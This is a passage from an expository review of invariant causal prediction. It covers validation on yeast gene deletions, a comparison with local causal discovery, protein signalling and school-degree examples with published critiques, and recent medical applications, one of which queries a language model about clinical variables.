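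A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in normal cells. The deletion also had to push the deleted gene's own activity that far, which it didn't do in 38 strains. By this criterion, 9.2% of random guesses would be correct. The criterion is fairly generous, because about 2% of pairs would meet it by chance even if no gene affected any other. It also counts indirect effects, so it can't confirm that a cause is direct.

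Six of the eight Method II predictions that could be checked against the data were correct. If the pairs are independent, random guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Peters and colleagues compared this result with the eight highest-ranked pairs from each alternative method. GIES had two correct, as did IDA, which estimates effects from a graph learned on the normal cells. Ranking pairs by correlation gave one correct pair using normal cells only and two using all the data. Random guessing gets two or more right about 16% of the time, so none of these alternatives clearly beat chance. LiNGAM, the best method for exact recovery in the simulations, was too slow to run on so many genes.

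The success rate depended on the details of the procedure, especially on the cutoff for the best-fitting set's p-value:

| Version | Best p-value above 0.1 | Best p-value above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Method II, boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Method II, lasso preselection | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Method I, boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Method I, lasso preselection | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

Nine correct predictions out of 21 is still far better than chance. But if the 21 include the original eight, only three of the 13 additional predictions were correct. The stricter threshold therefore seems to remove mostly incorrect predictions, as one would expect if many of the weaker models violate ICP's assumptions.

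Judging from these eight predictions alone, six of which were correct, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. ICP also found almost none of the roughly 800,000 gene pairs that meet the criterion for a true effect, although many of those effects are indirect and some are noise.

Peters and colleagues thought the data probably violate the assumption of no hidden confounders. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) uses gene expression as its main example of hidden confounding, because standard measurements miss some of the relevant regulators. It adds selection bias as a second problem, since laboratories grow the cells for many generations before measuring them. Neither problem undermines the six correct predictions, because the deletions test the effects directly. Hidden confounding and selection bias could explain some of the wrong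 predictions, but so could noise, nonlinear effects or a deletion that disturbed other parts of the network.

### A simpler method on the same data

Later work repeated the test on a larger scale. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues published software and further validation in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016). Versteeg and Mooij report in *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data* (2019) that ICP's predictions agreed significantly with held-out deletions and with several outside reference sets.

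Versteeg and Mooij then asked whether local causal discovery (LCD), which Gregory Cooper proposed in 1997, could do as well. LCD tests one pair of genes at a time and reports X as a cause of Y if conditioning on X removes Y's dependence on the environment.

They used 262 samples of normal cells and the same 1,479 deletions, which they divided into five parts, using each part in turn as the test set. They checked about nine million pairs by measuring how much each deletion changed each gene's activity, in standard deviations of that gene's activity in normal cells. Both methods could use boosting to preselect up to eight candidates per target.

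With this preselection, LCD, a simpler method, came close to ICP's accuracy and needed less computation. The simple correlation rankings in the 2016 study had not come close. The choice between two statistical tests made no visible difference.

This is less surprising when there is only one cause to find. ICP then reports X if it accepts {X} and rejects both the empty set and every other set without X. LCD checks almost the same pattern. ICP's advantage is that it can find several causes together. If the environment affects Y through both X₁ and X₂, Y still depends on the environment given either one alone, so LCD reports neither.

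LCD also partly addresses the problem of hidden confounders. Under faithfulness and without selection bias, the pattern it tests for implies that X causes Y and that no hidden variable affects both. Confounding elsewhere in the network does not invalidate this conclusion. The reported cause may be indirect, but the deletion experiments cannot distinguish direct from indirect causes anyway.

### Protein signalling

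ICP did much worse on a well-known set of experiments on human immune cells. In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 signalling proteins, with and without various chemical interventions. Their own method recovered 15 known connections, missed three and proposed two new ones.

The Stanford group that had listed ICP's possible failures applied it to each of the 11 proteins, using only environments without an intervention on that protein. ICP rejected every set of predictors for nine of them. For the other two, it reported an effect of PIP3 on PIP2, which was already known, and effects of Mek and Jnk on PIP3, which matched nothing in the literature. The group suspected that the linear model was too restrictive.

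Peters and colleagues replied that some interventions might have acted on the target. In their own analysis, they ran ICP on pairs of environments. They described the results as rather different from the Stanford group's and in reasonable agreement with the "speculated" true network.

The reply does not fully explain the difference, because the Stanford group had already left out the environments with known interventions on the target. It would do so if some chemicals also acted on proteins other than the intended ones. But analysing pairs can also produce more findings because each test uses less data and is therefore less likely to detect a small violation and reject every set. Whether the extra findings are correct depends on which sets the tests do not reject.

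ICP rejected nine models, which suggests that at least one of its assumptions was violated but doesn't show which. The experiments measured only 11 of the many molecules that affect one another in a cell, so hidden confounding is one possible explanation. Nonlinear effects or an intervention that acted directly on the target could also explain the rejections.

### School pupils and college degrees

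The 2016 paper's main social science example uses data on 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The target is whether a pupil later earned at least a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two groups at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, ten miles, and looked for causes among 13 variables, including test scores, family income and the parents' education.

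The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 sets. Two variables appear in every accepted set and are therefore significant: the test score (a positive effect) and having a father without a college degree (a negative one). Only 2,048 sets contain both variables, so the test accepted about three quarters of the sets it could have accepted without losing either finding. The data provide little information about the other 11 variables.

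In the published discussion, Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton questioned the use of distance to define the environments. Labour economists have long used distance as an instrument for college attendance because they think living near a college makes attendance more likely. That would be a direct effect of the environment on the target, which ICP does not allow. Bhattacharya and Linton also pointed out that families who value education may choose to live near colleges.

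If distance affected degrees directly, the test should reject every set, given enough data. It accepted 1,565 sets, which suggests that any direct effect left after accounting for the other variables is small. But if pupils far from a college also have lower test scores, for example, the regression can attribute some of the effect of distance to the scores. The set then passes, and the test score looks more clearly like a cause than it should.

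Bhattacharya and Linton also suggested checking whether splitting the data by other definitions of "near" and "far" selects the same variables. Different selections could still be consistent with the theory, since each split may reveal different causes. Peters and colleagues replied that some splits are more informative than others. But if the assumptions are wrong, different splits can produce different errors.

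Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens noticed that a single accepted set seemed to be responsible for several non-significant results, such as the one for low income. One set with a coefficient near zero is enough to make the final interval include zero. They also worried about unmeasured differences between groups of pupils. The analysis cannot rule out hidden confounding, and no later experiment could check the two reported causes.

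### The challenge from social science

Even if both findings are correct, they may have little value. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all 13 variables to have some causal influence on graduation. If so, ICP cannot select a false cause, even if its assumptions fail badly, because all 13 are true causes. They considered the method more useful for genes, where most pairs have no direct connection.

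Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard University, challenged researchers in causal discovery to find one application in the social sciences that teaches us something new, with results that are "neither trivial nor absurd". He called it "hardly surprising" that test scores influence college degrees. He argued that many causal structures usually fit social data equally well. Methods often choose among them by preferring few connections, but in social science nearly everything influences everything else. He was more optimistic about gene networks, where researchers can use the methods to generate hypotheses and then test them in experiments.

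ICP's guarantee does not require connections to be sparse, so the part of VanderWeele's argument about sparsity applies less to ICP than to many other methods. Dense connections mainly reduce its power. If a target has ten causes with similar roles, each can partly substitute for the others, and many sets pass the test. This probably happened in the school data, where Li and Goeman could show that at least five of a group of eight variables are causes, although ICP identified only two.

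Peters and colleagues supported the challenge and suggested that convincing examples might be missing because the data were too poor, the questions badly posed, or the answers uninteresting. They agreed that one should treat the reported set with caution when connections are dense, but added that ICP still gives confidence intervals for the size of each effect. These intervals don't help much in the school example, since all but two include zero.

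Experiments are a more promising way to meet the challenge than splitting existing data. Waldorp and colleagues think combining ICP with designs that intervene on one variable after another could help psychologists discover or confirm particular pathways. Random assignment would answer the objection that people with different backgrounds end up in different environments, but two attitudes could still share unmeasured influences, and an intervention could still act directly on the target.

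### Recent medical applications

Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 have used invariance where researchers can check some of the results. In the body mass index study by García Meixide and Ríos Insua, the model made good predictions for Madrid, but the data could not confirm that physical activity is a cause. The causal conclusion assumes that hidden confounding is constant across provinces.

In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) applied ICP to a language model's answers. They described three invented patients to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and asked whether the third was more similar to the first or the second. All three patients had a value for one variable, such as lung capacity, but only the third had a value for another, such as smoking history. They changed these values to estimate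 how strongly the model's answers linked the two variables. The estimates varied less than the model's answers to direct questions about correlations.

To create environments, they described different groups of patients in the prompt. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the groups were long-term smokers, city residents exposed to polluted air, and patients from a rural obesity clinic. For multiple sclerosis, they differed in the type and stage of the disease. ICP then tested three candidate causes for each of nine clinical measurements and reported five links:

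| Reported cause | Target | At a 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking history | Gas transfer in the lungs | Remains |
| Fine-particle pollution | Total lung capacity | Disappears |
| Body mass index | Resistance in the small airways | Disappears |
| Volume of severe brain lesions | Disability score | Disappears |
| GFAP, a protein in the blood | Hand function | Remains |

The last column follows from the published p-values. Kabus and colleagues used a 5% level, and several p-values were very close to it. For example, the set containing only body mass index passed with a p-value of 0.056, while the one containing only smoking history failed with 0.048. At a level below 4.8%, both sets would pass, and ICP would select no variables because the two sets have none in common.

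A more serious problem is that the published tests cover only non-empty sets. The test compares regression slopes, and the empty set has none, so the test could never reject it. If the empty set counted as accepted, ICP would report no causes for any target. Leaving it out allows ICP to report causes, but removes the usual guarantee when none of the three candidates is a cause, because the true set is then the empty set, which was not tested.

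Kabus and colleagues also found no cause for FEV1/FVC, a standard measure of airway obstruction that is clearly related to smoking, and took this as a sign of ICP's caution. But the test rejected all seven non-empty sets for this target, with p-values of 0.003 or less, which suggests that the invariance assumption failed rather than that evidence was lacking. The same happened, less strongly, for walking speed in multiple sclerosis.

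Kabus and colleagues compared the five links with the clinical literature and found most of them plausible, though they called the pollution link tentative and the GFAP link exploratory. This check is weak because the language model was trained on much the same literature, so a plausible link may only show that the model reproduces what doctors already believe. They acknowledge that their method recovers associations implied by the model, not measured in patients. With only three candidate causes per target, they also could not rule out hidden confounding. Testing the links would require data from real patients.
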